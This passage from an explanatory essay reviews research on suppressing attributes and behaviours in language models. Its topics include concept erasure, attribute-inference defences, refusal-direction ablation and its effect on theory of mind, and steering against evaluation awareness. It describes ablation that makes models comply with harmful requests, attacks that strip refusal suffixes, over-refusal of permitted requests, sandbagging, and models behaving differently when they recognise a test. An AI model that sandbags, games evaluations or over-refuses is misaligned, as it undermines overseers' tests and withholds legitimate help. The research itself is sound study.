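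| Mentions, race | 71.5% → 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% | 39% | −1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% → 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% | 16% | 7% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% → 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% | 22% | 9% |

The attacker's results show that most of the information about age and gender was still there, even though suppression would be close to 100% in every row if measured by the adversary's score.

Stronger settings sometimes hid more. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%, with sentiment accuracy at 63.8%. With ten, the model could not learn the main task at all. Sentiment accuracy did not fall steadily as suppression increased, however. Three adversaries hid race almost as well as one (the attacker scored 56.5%) and left sentiment accuracy at 66.5%, only 0.9 points below the original. Most of the 2.7-point drop with a single adversary was therefore either unnecessary for hiding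 race or due to chance variation between training runs.

Balancing the data also kept the necessary loss low, because a writer's race did not help predict the sentiment. In real data, the attribute and the task are often related. Suppose 80% of men's tweets are positive and 20% of women's are. A classifier whose predictions reveal nothing about gender must label the same share of each group positive. If that share is half, the classifier mislabels at least 30% of each group, and no other share gives a lower total error. Perfect suppression by any method therefore limits accuracy to 70%.

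Elazar and Goldberg built unbalanced datasets of this kind. On their sentiment and race dataset, adversarial training lowered sentiment accuracy from 79.5% to 76.8%, and the attacker still recovered race 60.6% of the time. If that dataset had the same 80/20 split, the 76.8% is also a sign of leakage, because a classifier with no information about race could not exceed 70%.

### Reading a probe

The attacker is a probe, so it may have learned to work out race from a representation that doesn't encode it explicitly. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition every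 time it appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label.

A linear probe, which computes weighted sums of the numbers in the representation, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because a probe that can memorise tens of thousands of arbitrary labels could also have memorised each word's usual part of speech. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced its score on real parts of speech only to 97.2%, but reduced its score on the random labels to 80.6%.

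A high control score doesn't always discredit a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on a similar control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random labels don't keep the needed information out of the representation, because the representation identifies the word and the word determines the label.

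The right control depends on which shortcut the probe might be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. A probe for age could take a similar shortcut through subject matter, since students often write about exams, for example. Shuffling the age labels among texts on the same subject would show whether the probe had detected anything about age beyond the subject.

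How much these controls matter depends on the claim. A probe that computes the writer's age from the words is weak evidence that the model itself represents the age. But the same probe refutes the claim that nobody can recover the age from the representation, because an attacker can use any shortcut that works. Subtracting the control score when testing this second claim would make the leak look smaller than it is.

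### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A model may not use an attribute that its representation contains, in which case deleting the attribute should not hurt its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting grammatical properties from the representations of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Their method trains a linear probe to predict the property, removes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats until linear probes are barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, in a version of the test that left those words visible in the input.

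As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. Experiments that steer models also use random directions as controls. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
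| Names of people, places, etc. | 133 | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from always guessing the same answer, but deleting this information did not hurt the model's performance. Deleting part-of-speech information lowered performance by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 4 or 5. Across the six properties the researchers tested, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much performance would fall after deletion.

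The last row shows why the control is necessary. Deleting grammatical relations lowered BERT's score by 87 points, but deleting 738 randomly chosen directions out of the 768 in its representation lowered it by 82. Elazar and colleagues list grammatical relations among the properties that matter for word prediction, but this comparison gives little support for that.

A second control helps separate necessary from excess loss. After the deletion, the researchers supplied the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy returns, the missing property explains the damage; otherwise, the method deleted something else as well. With parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.26%, slightly above where it started, because retraining adds a few points. With grammatical relations, it reached only 73.78%, so at least 20 points of that loss were excess. The same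 control would work for a hidden attribute such as age.

### A guarantee for linear probes

Deleting hundreds of directions to remove one property is wasteful. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes a property from a representation in a single step, with a proof that no linear probe can then detect it. The proof rests on a simple condition. Let x be the representation of a text and z the attribute. A linear probe is useless for predicting z exactly when every group has the same average representation:

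E[x | z = i] = E[x] for every group i

A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average text. Probes usually learn by minimising a convex loss, a measure of error that never improves when scores spread out around their average. A probe therefore does no better on the real texts than it would if each were replaced by its group's average. If the groups' averages are identical, the probe does no better than if it gave every text the same score.

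To make the averages identical while changing the representation as little as possible, *LEACE* uses

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

W rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from x. To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, this method removed 17 dimensions, whereas the repeated method removed 360 and still left some of the information behind.

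The guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of probe. Suppose the cleaned representation is a single number. Every older writer gets 0, a third of the younger writers get −2, and the rest get +1. Both groups average 0, so the condition holds and a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. A probe that checks whether the number differs from 0 identifies every writer's age group. Even the raw number is informative, because a randomly chosen younger writer has a higher number than an older one two-thirds of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this last point about tests that score a probe by how well it ranks people.

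That paper also distinguishes hiding an attribute overall from hiding it within each category of the main task. This distinction may explain a result in *LEACE*, which removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and tested how well a classifier could still predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The classifier had recognised some professions better in men and others better in women, and the typical gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the altered representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. Equal averages for men and women over all biographies don't imply equal averages among nurses or among surgeons, so a refitted classifier may still find gender differences within a profession.

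*LEACE* also compared two methods that give the same linear guarantee, so their losses can be compared at equal suppression. The researchers deleted parts of speech at every layer of several language models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text. In LLaMA 7B, the error was 0.69 both before any deletion and after deleting random directions. It rose to 1.73 with the LEACE method and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that ignores correlations between features. The 1.04 bits that LEACE added are an upper limit on the necessary loss for this kind of deletion, so at least 1.51 of the 2.55 bits that SAL added were excess loss. These figures don't indicate how much error hiding a writer's age would add, because language models rely on parts of speech in every sentence. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts.

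### The cost of hiding an attribute from any probe

To stop non-linear probes as well, a method must make the representation statistically independent of the attribute, so that neither gives any information about the other. *LEACE* expresses doubt that this can be done in general without damaging the representation. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and no practical method could find it to remove it.

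Later methods aim to make the representation nearly independent of the attribute and accept some loss of performance on the main task. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) removes the attribute by reducing the number of dimensions in the representation. On all of its datasets, including one for race drawn from the same collection of tweets that Elazar and Goldberg used, stronger erasure went with worse performance on the main task. On one dataset, erasure improved little beyond a certain point, while performance on the main task kept falling. Two earlier non-linear methods hid gender well but substantially reduced performance on the main task.

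In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) set out to measure how a model's losses build up as they erase an attribute from its representation. They use HSIC, which sums the squared correlations between smooth functions of the representation and smooth functions of the attribute. With suitable functions, HSIC is zero only when the representation and attribute are independent. Their method trains a series of small networks. Each reduces the representation's dependence on the attribute while preserving its dependence on the main task and on the original representation. After each network, another step makes task-relevant information easier for the next network to find.

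Akbari and colleagues report that earlier non-linear methods left gender partly recoverable from the biographies. Their own method kept more accuracy on the main task at every level of erasure. They also found that erasure reduced accuracy less on representations from more capable language models, and suggest that these models keep attributes more clearly separated. This is some evidence against the view that suppression sacrifices more accuracy as models improve. But the result covers only attributes read from a fixed representation, and a model that reasons in several steps could infer the attribute again from whatever is left.

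*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains a network to compress the representation and then rebuild it with the attribute supplied separately. The compressed version doesn't need to contain the attribute, since the rebuilding step receives it separately. The paper proves that, under its stated assumptions, no probe can recover the attribute if the compressed version is independent of it and the rebuilding is perfect. It also reports a better trade-off than competing methods, without using labels for the main task. Even a perfect method cannot avoid the 70% limit in the earlier example, because that limit comes from the relation between gender and sentiment in the data.

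### Chatbots that guess from ordinary text

Anyone can ask a chatbot to infer a writer's age, so no probe is needed. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can accurately infer personal attributes from online comments that never state them. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who mentions being "a bloke in Montreal" while reminiscing about James Bond films. The model infers from "bloke" that the writer is male.

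Yan and colleagues argue that developers can't simply weaken a model's reasoning to prevent such guesses without making the model less useful, but they don't test this claim. Their defences change the user's text before it is posted and leave the model unchanged. The first, TRACE, uses a language model to rewrite the revealing parts. It changed the Bond fan to "a person in a city", and the model then guessed that the writer was female.

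The second, called RPS, keeps the text and adds a suffix that makes the model refuse to guess. To find the suffix, a program starts with a phrase written by a person, replaces a few pieces of it at random, and keeps any change that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "I". Once that probability reaches 80%, the program searches for changes that make the next word "cannot" or "apologize". The search requires access to the model's probabilities, so Yan and colleagues optimised suffixes only for open models.

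On a set of synthetic comments, the suffix reduced the share of correct guesses from 53.71% to 1.71% for Llama2-7B, from 57.14% to 0% for Llama3.1-8B, and from 49.71% to 6.48% for a small DeepSeek model. The next table shows the results for three attributes with Llama2-13B.

| Correct guesses | No defence | Rewritten text (TRACE) | Refusal suffix (RPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 36.36% | 23.64% | 0% |
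| Gender | 79.25% | 52.83% | 0% |
| Location | 73.61% | 6.94% | 0% |

The suffix and the rewriting protect the writer's gender about equally well. The model's accuracy is 52.83% on the rewritten text and 0% with the suffix, but the 0% comes from counting every refusal as a wrong answer. An attacker who meets a refusal can guess male or female at random and be right about half the time, which is hardly worse than 52.83%.

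Yan and colleagues correct for this in a second measure, which scores each refusal as a random guess. On that measure, Llama2-7B's accuracy with the suffix is 14.10% instead of 1.71%, and Llama3.1-8B's is 13.48% instead of 0%. Since Llama3.1-8B apparently refused every time, 13.48% is the chance level for this dataset. For Llama3.1-8B, the suppression formula gives 131% with the uncorrected score and 100% with the corrected one. The 131% only reflects refusals scored as errors, though in other cases a figure above 100% can mean that the model still identifies the right answer.

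The model kept its ability to infer the attributes, and an attacker can use that ability by removing the suffix. When Yan and colleagues cut characters from the end of the text, Llama2-7B's accuracy rose from 1.71% to 27.43%. When they had GPT-4o filter out strange-looking passages first, Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.90%.

Some models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, start to refuse but still give a guess. For these, the researchers search for a suffix that produces a particular wrong answer, which cut accuracy from 57.52% to 10.29%. If an attribute has only two options, however, anyone who knows about the defence can infer the right answer from a reliably wrong one.

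The paper reports a "utility" of about 98% for the refusal suffix. This figure measures how similar in meaning the user's comment with the suffix is to the original, as scored by a separate language model. It doesn't measure whether the chatbot can still do other things with the comment, such as translate or summarise it. A suffix designed to make answers begin with "I cannot" might well interfere with those requests too, so the collateral loss is unknown.

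### When refusal is mistaken for inability

If developers train a chatbot to refuse to guess personal attributes, its test scores can understate what it is able to do. It may refuse to guess a writer's age but still be able to infer it. It may also unnecessarily refuse permitted questions that it could have answered, and those refusals count as failures.

Unnecessary refusals are still a collateral loss, since the user doesn't get an answer. General benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting them. MMLU asks about subjects such as law and chemistry, so its questions rarely resemble a request to guess somebody's age. When researchers score it from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, as Wei and colleagues did, the model has no chance to refuse.

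A better test pairs requests the model should refuse with similar ones it should answer. A model that should not guess a user's age from a message should still be able to judge whether a story suits eight-year-olds, make a fictional teenager sound her age, and take account of an age the user has stated. The requests it should answer are the near-neighbour test. The scores in this example are invented.

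| Invented scores | Refuses to guess a user's age | Refuses a permitted request about age | General benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 1% | 70% |
| Model A | 95% | 3% | 70% |
| Model B | 95% | 40% | 70% |

Models A and B differ only in the middle column, which shows that B refuses 40% of legitimate requests. To find out whether B has also lost any ability, experimenters can repeat the refused requests as multiple-choice questions. If B answers them well, the suppression has changed only when it answers, which further training may be able to correct; if not, the suppression has also damaged what the model can do.

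Yan and colleagues count partial refusals, in which the answer opens with an apology but then gives the guess anyway, separately from complete refusals. This separation is necessary because an automatic scorer that checks only the opening words would record partial refusals as successful ones.

Complete refusals don't guarantee secrecy either. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that a model's answers to harmless requests can still carry private information that it refuses to state.

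## Stopping models from claiming minds while keeping their understanding of minds

Developers also train chatbots not to say that they are conscious or have feelings, since such claims can reinforce delusions in vulnerable users. This training might damage theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. A tutor needs this ability to see what a pupil has misunderstood. In humans, theory of mind includes attributing mental states to oneself. Some psychologists think that people who attribute feelings to a car are applying the same ability to something that isn't human. If language models work similarly, a model trained to deny having a mind might get worse at understanding the minds of others.

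Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested this on three small open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. All three had already been through safety training, so the researchers disabled part of what the training had done and observed the changes. If the training had suppressed claims to consciousness, those claims should increase. If it had also weakened the models' theory of mind, their scores on theory-of-mind tests should rise too.

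### Removing the refusal direction

Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in language models depends largely on a single direction in their activations. Removing that direction, a method called directional ablation, makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Kim and colleagues applied it to each model as follows:

1. They ran 260 harmful and 260 harmless instructions through the model and subtracted the average activations for the harmless ones from those for the harmful ones. Doing this at many points in the model gave many candidate directions.
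2. They kept a candidate only if adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions, and if removing it barely changed the model's answers to harmless instructions.
3. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose removal reduced refusals the most.
4. They removed that direction from the activations while the model was running.

The last step uses the formula

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

Here x is the list of activations, r is the chosen direction scaled to length 1, and rᵀx measures how far x extends along r. The ablation removes the part of x along r and leaves the rest unchanged, so if x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4). After the ablation, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2–8% to 82–100%, depending on the model and scoring method.

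### What came back

To measure the models' beliefs about minds, the researchers adapted a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how readily people see minds in non-human things. The models answered its 18 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, such as to what extent a cheetah experiences emotions or a car has free will. They also rated humans and themselves, and answered a question about belief in God. Each model answered every question 100 times before the ablation and 100 times after.

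The models' average rating of chatbots' minds rose by 2.28 points. Ratings rose by 2.13 points for technology, 2.32 for natural things such as mountains and the wind, and 1.62 for animals. The models' ratings of themselves rose by between 1.16 points (for being a person) and 2.87 (for being an agent). Ratings of humans rose by only 0.74, which was borderline statistically significant. The models gave a valid rating more than 99% of the time in both conditions, so their low original ratings were not refusals scored as zero.

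Three benchmarks tested theory of mind:

- MoToMQA presents short stories and asks whether statements about the characters' thoughts are true. The hardest statements concern beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, up to six levels deep.
- HI-ToM asks where characters think an object is after others have moved it or lied about it.
- SimpleToM asks what somebody will do next. In one question, Sarah puts a can of soup in her basket, and the can contains broken glass. The model has to realise that Sarah doesn't know about the glass and will pay for the soup.

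The researchers also used 300 MMLU questions and factual questions about the MoToMQA stories. None of the overall scores changed significantly after the ablation. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses claims about minds without disrupting social reasoning.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no cost"

The MMLU score rose by 2.11 points, with a p-value of .162. If the ablation had no effect, a change at least this large would occur about 16% of the time. The ablation could still have had a real effect, because a test with too few questions can miss one.

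A confidence interval shows which changes remain plausible. The paper gives none for these benchmarks, but we can estimate them from the p-values. The 2.11-point change has a p-value of .162, which puts it 1.40 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 2.11 / 1.40 = 1.51 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the change, from −0.9 to +5.1 points.

The last two columns of the table contain estimates of this kind rather than figures from the paper. The SimpleToM row uses the paper's standard error instead, because its p-value appears to include a correction for multiple tests. Using the standard errors in the paper's supplement would make the MMLU and HI-ToM intervals slightly wider.

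| Benchmark | Questions | Change after ablation (points) | p | Estimated 95% interval | Change the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, theory of mind | 70 | +2.38 | .485 | −4.3 to +9.1 | 9.5 |
| HI-ToM | 200 | −4.17 | .063 | −8.6 to +0.2 | 6.3 |
| SimpleToM | 400 | +0.75 | .752 | −2.4 to +3.9 | 4.5 |
| MMLU | 300 | +2.11 | .162 | −0.9 to +5.1 | 4.2 |

The ablation removes the suppression, so a rise in score afterwards counts as a loss caused by the suppression. The MMLU result is therefore compatible with a loss of up to about five points. By comparison, the unlearning method RMU lowered the MMLU score by 1.1 points in the model that Ko and colleagues examined.

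The last column concerns statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. A real drop of three points on MMLU would have reached significance only about half the time. On MoToMQA, the drop would have to be almost ten points for the study to detect it reliably.

Averaging over the three models may also hide real differences between them. On MoToMQA's theory-of-mind questions, Llama's score fell by 8.6 points while the two Gemma models' scores rose by 10.0 and 5.7. With only 70 questions, these changes amount to six, seven and four answers, so they could easily be due to chance.

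Researchers use an equivalence test to support a claim of no meaningful difference. They first decide on the smallest change that would matter, say two points. They then test separately whether the data rule out a rise of at least that size and a fall of at least that size. If the data rule out both, the true change is probably too small to matter. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. A developer worried only about lost ability needs only the test for a fall.

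The same researchers repeated the ablation in a July follow-up, which makes such a test possible. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of 0.00 points on MMLU, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to +1.73. This passes an equivalence test with a two-point margin. The HI-ToM result also passes, with a change of +0.17 and a 90% interval of about −1.5 to +1.8. The MoToMQA result fails because its 90% interval runs from about −5.3 to +2.4. This margin is only an illustration, and researchers should choose theirs before seeing the data.

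These figures are much better evidence of a small effect than the p-values from March. But the July scoring compares the probabilities of the answer options without letting the model reason first. The March results in the table came from models that reasoned step by step, as chatbots usually do with hard questions. The narrow July intervals therefore don't rule out a loss in that kind of reasoning.

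### Why removing refusal does not undo the training

Even a precise null result would show only that the ablation changed little. Safety training adjusts parameters throughout a model, so it could weaken theory of mind in ways that removing one direction from the activations would not reverse. In that case, the ablated model's scores would not rise.

The ablation may also cause damage that cancels out a recovery. The fall of about four points on HI-ToM could be chance, or it could be a two-point recovery combined with six points of new damage. Removing random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, would help estimate the damage. Kim and colleagues report no such control for the ability tests.

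The way the researchers chose the direction also makes a null result more likely. They rejected every candidate whose removal noticeably changed the model's answers to harmless instructions. Questions about where Sarah will take her soup are harmless, so the researchers would have been unlikely to choose a direction that affected both refusal and theory of mind.

A more direct experiment would train two copies of the same base model identically, except that only one would see examples of a chatbot denying that it is conscious. Any difference in theory of mind between the copies would come from those examples. Kim and colleagues mention in the follow-up that when they began their work, suppressing claims of self-consciousness did make every model they studied worse at theory of mind, and that this changed with newer releases, but they give no figures. If they are right, the early damage was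 excess loss, since later models avoided it.

The researchers also looked for a link inside Llama, comparing it before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. They measured the angle between a "safety" direction, which separates refusals from compliance, and a direction that separates affirming minds in non-human things from denying them. After training, this angle had widened from 97 to 122 degrees in the last layer, and its cosine had fallen by an average of 0.167 across all layers. The cosine did not change significantly when they replaced the questions about minds with questions about physical properties, such as a robot's durability. This suggests that the trained model represents attributing minds to non-human things as somewhat like complying with a harmful request.

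The average cosine for theory of mind changed by only 0.001. The researchers obtained the theory-of-mind direction by contrasting right and wrong answers about characters in stories, so the result is evidence that Llama does not treat right answers about minds as unsafe. It does not measure how good Llama is at finding those answers.

Kim and colleagues argue that training against malicious use unintentionally suppressed the models' claims about minds. They point out that 97.7% of their 260 harmful instructions did not treat the AI as having human qualities. However, these are the instructions they used to find the refusal direction, not the ones Meta and Google used to train the models. The companies may well have trained their models to deny being conscious, and the refusal direction may reflect that training too.

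### Changed attitudes and lost abilities

The ablation also changed answers that no ability benchmark covers. The next table, from the July follow-up, compares the models' ratings with those of 500 people in the United States. Its last column shows the effect of steering the models towards claims of consciousness.

| Average rating of minds (0–10) | People in the US | Original models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added |
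|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Humans | not asked | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |
| The model itself | not asked | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |

The original models rated the minds of animals more than two points lower than people did. This concerns Kim and colleagues because there is a good deal of scientific evidence that animals have minds of various kinds. For the other three categories that people rated, the original models' ratings were close to the human average, and removing the refusal direction moved them further from it.

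Belief in God also increased, but the size of the change depended heavily on how the researchers measured it. In March, it rose by an average of 2.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That average combined a rise of 6.0 in Gemma-2-2B with no change in Gemma-2-9B. When the models answered without reasoning first, the average rise was 0.43, and Gemma-2-2B did not change. In July, with a different question and a scale from 1 to 6, the average rose from 4.58 to 4.81.

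These collateral changes are not necessarily losses. Giving cheetahs a 4 for emotions isn't a mistake in the way that a wrong answer to an MMLU question is, because the human average shows how typical an answer is, not whether it is true. The change can still matter to users, since a model that rates cows as having little mental life may give different advice about farming.

Researchers could test whether the models have also lost an ability by asking them to predict how most Americans would answer the same questions. A model that predicts these answers accurately still understands the common view of animals, even if it gives a different view as its own. If it can't, it has lost an understanding that would be useful to a pollster or a novelist. Kim and colleagues suggest in the follow-up that the suppression may make models worse at simulating human interests, but their survey didn't test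 this because it asked the models for their own answers.

That survey had 95 questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. Steering towards consciousness brought the models' answers closer to those of Americans in all five areas. For example, the average answer on whether there is life after death moved from −0.73 to +0.53 on a scale where −1 is "no" and +1 is "yes". The human average was +0.61.

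The last column of the table seems inconsistent with this improvement. The steered models rated cars and televisions almost the same as they rated humans, and every category ended up between 6.8 and 7.6. People distinguish sharply between a cheetah and a television, as the original models did, but the steered models hardly do. Steering may just have made the models more inclined to agree or to choose high numbers. The durability questions could help check this, because if steering changed only how the models attribute minds, it should not make them rate robots as more durable. Kim and colleagues used those questions to compare directions inside Llama, but they report no durability ratings.

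Steering also reduced the HI-ToM score by 6.83 points from 40.5% (95% interval −10.14 to −3.53). The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the changes in belief as not impairing theory of mind. The researchers chose the steering strength partly by keeping each model's MMLU score within four points of its original level, so they allowed some general damage. Steering with a random direction of the same size would show whether the drop on HI-ToM has anything to do with consciousness.

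A claim to be conscious also differs from an inference such as working out that Wyatt is Camila's child, because the model doesn't have to reach it from evidence that it uses for other purposes. The model can learn to answer "no" to one kind of question and keep all its other knowledge and methods. Yudkowsky's argument about linked facts therefore gives little reason to expect the model to lose much here, and a small loss is not evidence against the argument. A better test would be to stop a model from inferring whether its user is lying, then check whether it can still tell when a character in a story is lying.

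### Disabling the units used for theory of mind

Yudkowsky's example was an AI that models its programmers well enough to manipulate them. Stopping the AI from claiming to be conscious would not prevent this; developers would have to weaken its theory of mind, at least when it reasons about its programmers.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, disabled parts of language models that respond to theory-of-mind problems to test whether the models also use them for pragmatics (understanding what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint). To find these parts, they searched for units (single numbers in a layer's output) that responded differently to two kinds of story. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model must say where Tom will look. In a matching story, a bus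 company changes its timetable after printing it, and the model must say what the printed copy shows. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first requires the model to think about a belief.

The researchers set up to 1% of a model's units to zero, choosing those with the largest differences. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units with the smallest differences. They tested 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using eight combinations of stories and selection rules.

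Zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on theory of mind by 0.25 and on pragmatics by 0.30, in the units of the researchers' statistical model, which are not percentage points. But zeroing the control units also did considerable damage. The theory-of-mind units lowered theory of mind by only 0.06 more than the control units did, and pragmatics by only 0.07 more, so about three-quarters of each fall was not specific to them. This additional damage came mainly from three of the eight combinations. It was largest for units that the researchers had found with stories about economic games, where it accounted for 0.49 of the 0.59-unit fall in theory of mind.

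Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear fall on two benchmarks of general language ability, one testing grammar and the other testing whether one sentence follows from another. The estimated fall was 0.13, but the 95% interval ran from −0.10 to +0.35, so general language ability could have fallen as much as pragmatics did. They also could not show that pragmatics fell more than general language ability.

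Two further tests, run on 13 of the models, measured entity tracking (remembering which box contains which object) and reasoning by analogy. For most of the eight combinations, zeroing the theory-of-mind units did the most damage to entity tracking. It generally did less damage to reasoning by analogy. The connection with entity tracking makes sense, because a model can't work out where Tom thinks his keys are without following where the keys have been.

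The two groups' findings are compatible. Kim and colleagues changed what the models claimed about minds and found no clear change in how well the models reasoned about them. Tsvilodub and colleagues damaged the reasoning itself and found that related abilities also got worse. A developer who tried to prevent manipulation by zeroing these units would probably also make the model worse at recognising irony and keeping track of objects.

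Some of that damage may be excess loss, since setting a unit to zero also erases whatever else it contributes. Tsvilodub and colleagues list zeroing units as a limitation. They found no clear difference in the damage between smaller and larger models, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether theory of mind and neighbouring abilities become easier or harder to separate as models grow.

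## Stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves during the test roughly as it will in use. A model that recognises the test may refuse a harmful request that it would accept from a customer. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators would therefore like to suppress the inference "this is a test" during testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often talked about being evaluated that the results would not be reliable.

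Evaluators alter the model only during the test, and users get the unaltered version, so they never experience the collateral loss. The loss can still distort the test. A model that has become worse at planning may fail at a deception that the released version could carry out, and a confused model may agree to requests it would normally refuse.

Models don't always behave better when they have reason to suspect a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it instead added that the situation was real.

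### Building the steering vector

The usual method is steering with a vector that separates tests from ordinary use:

1. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest a test or real use (deployment).
2. They run the prompts through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. They subtract the average activation for deployment prompts from the average for test prompts.
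4. While the model answers new prompts, they add a multiple of the result to its activations.

In symbols:

v = E[x | test] − E[x | deployment]

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the list of activations, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards treating the prompt as a test, and a negative α pushes it away. Heidari and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the signs. They also scale the vector so that a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. Other researchers scale differently, so a strength of 0.8 may be a much bigger push in one paper than in another.

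The same vector can serve as a probe, by measuring how far each prompt's activations extend along it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their vector from questions such as whether the model was in a test, each answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The probe reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random vectors and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. The probe also classified 94.2% of the prompts in one sandbagging dataset as tests.

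Nguyen and colleagues told the model to sandbag on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the vector recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy at every strength they tried, while adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in deployment recovered 83%. They suggest that the model doesn't use its representation of tests when it is told to sandbag. *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, an essay about a smaller Llama model, also separates recognizing a test from sandbagging and, judging by its title, reaches the same conclusion.

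Nguyen and colleagues also tried steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many components, some of which have a recognisable meaning. The best feature recovered 25% of the lost accuracy, bringing the model to about 26%. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%, bringing it to 25.0%, which is the score expected from guessing on these four-option questions. The sandbagging model scored below chance because it was avoiding right answers, so anything that disrupted its choices would have pushed it back towards 25%. The apparent recovery may therefore be no more than disruption, and they say that the features may merely have added noise.

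### Tests of awareness that disagree

To measure suppression, evaluators need a target test, and there are several candidates. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across as many as 37 open models. They included the following:

- **Recognising transcripts.** The model reads 500 chat conversations and judges whether each came from an evaluation. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, while people reached 0.819. Thirteen of the 37 models did no better than chance.
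- **Recognising purpose apart from format.** Some prompts look like benchmark questions but come from real use, and others look casual but come from tests. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 on the transcripts to 0.491 here, so it had probably been recognising the format.
- **Probing activations.** The best probe had an AUROC of 0.860, and in nearly every model the probe did better than the model's own answers.
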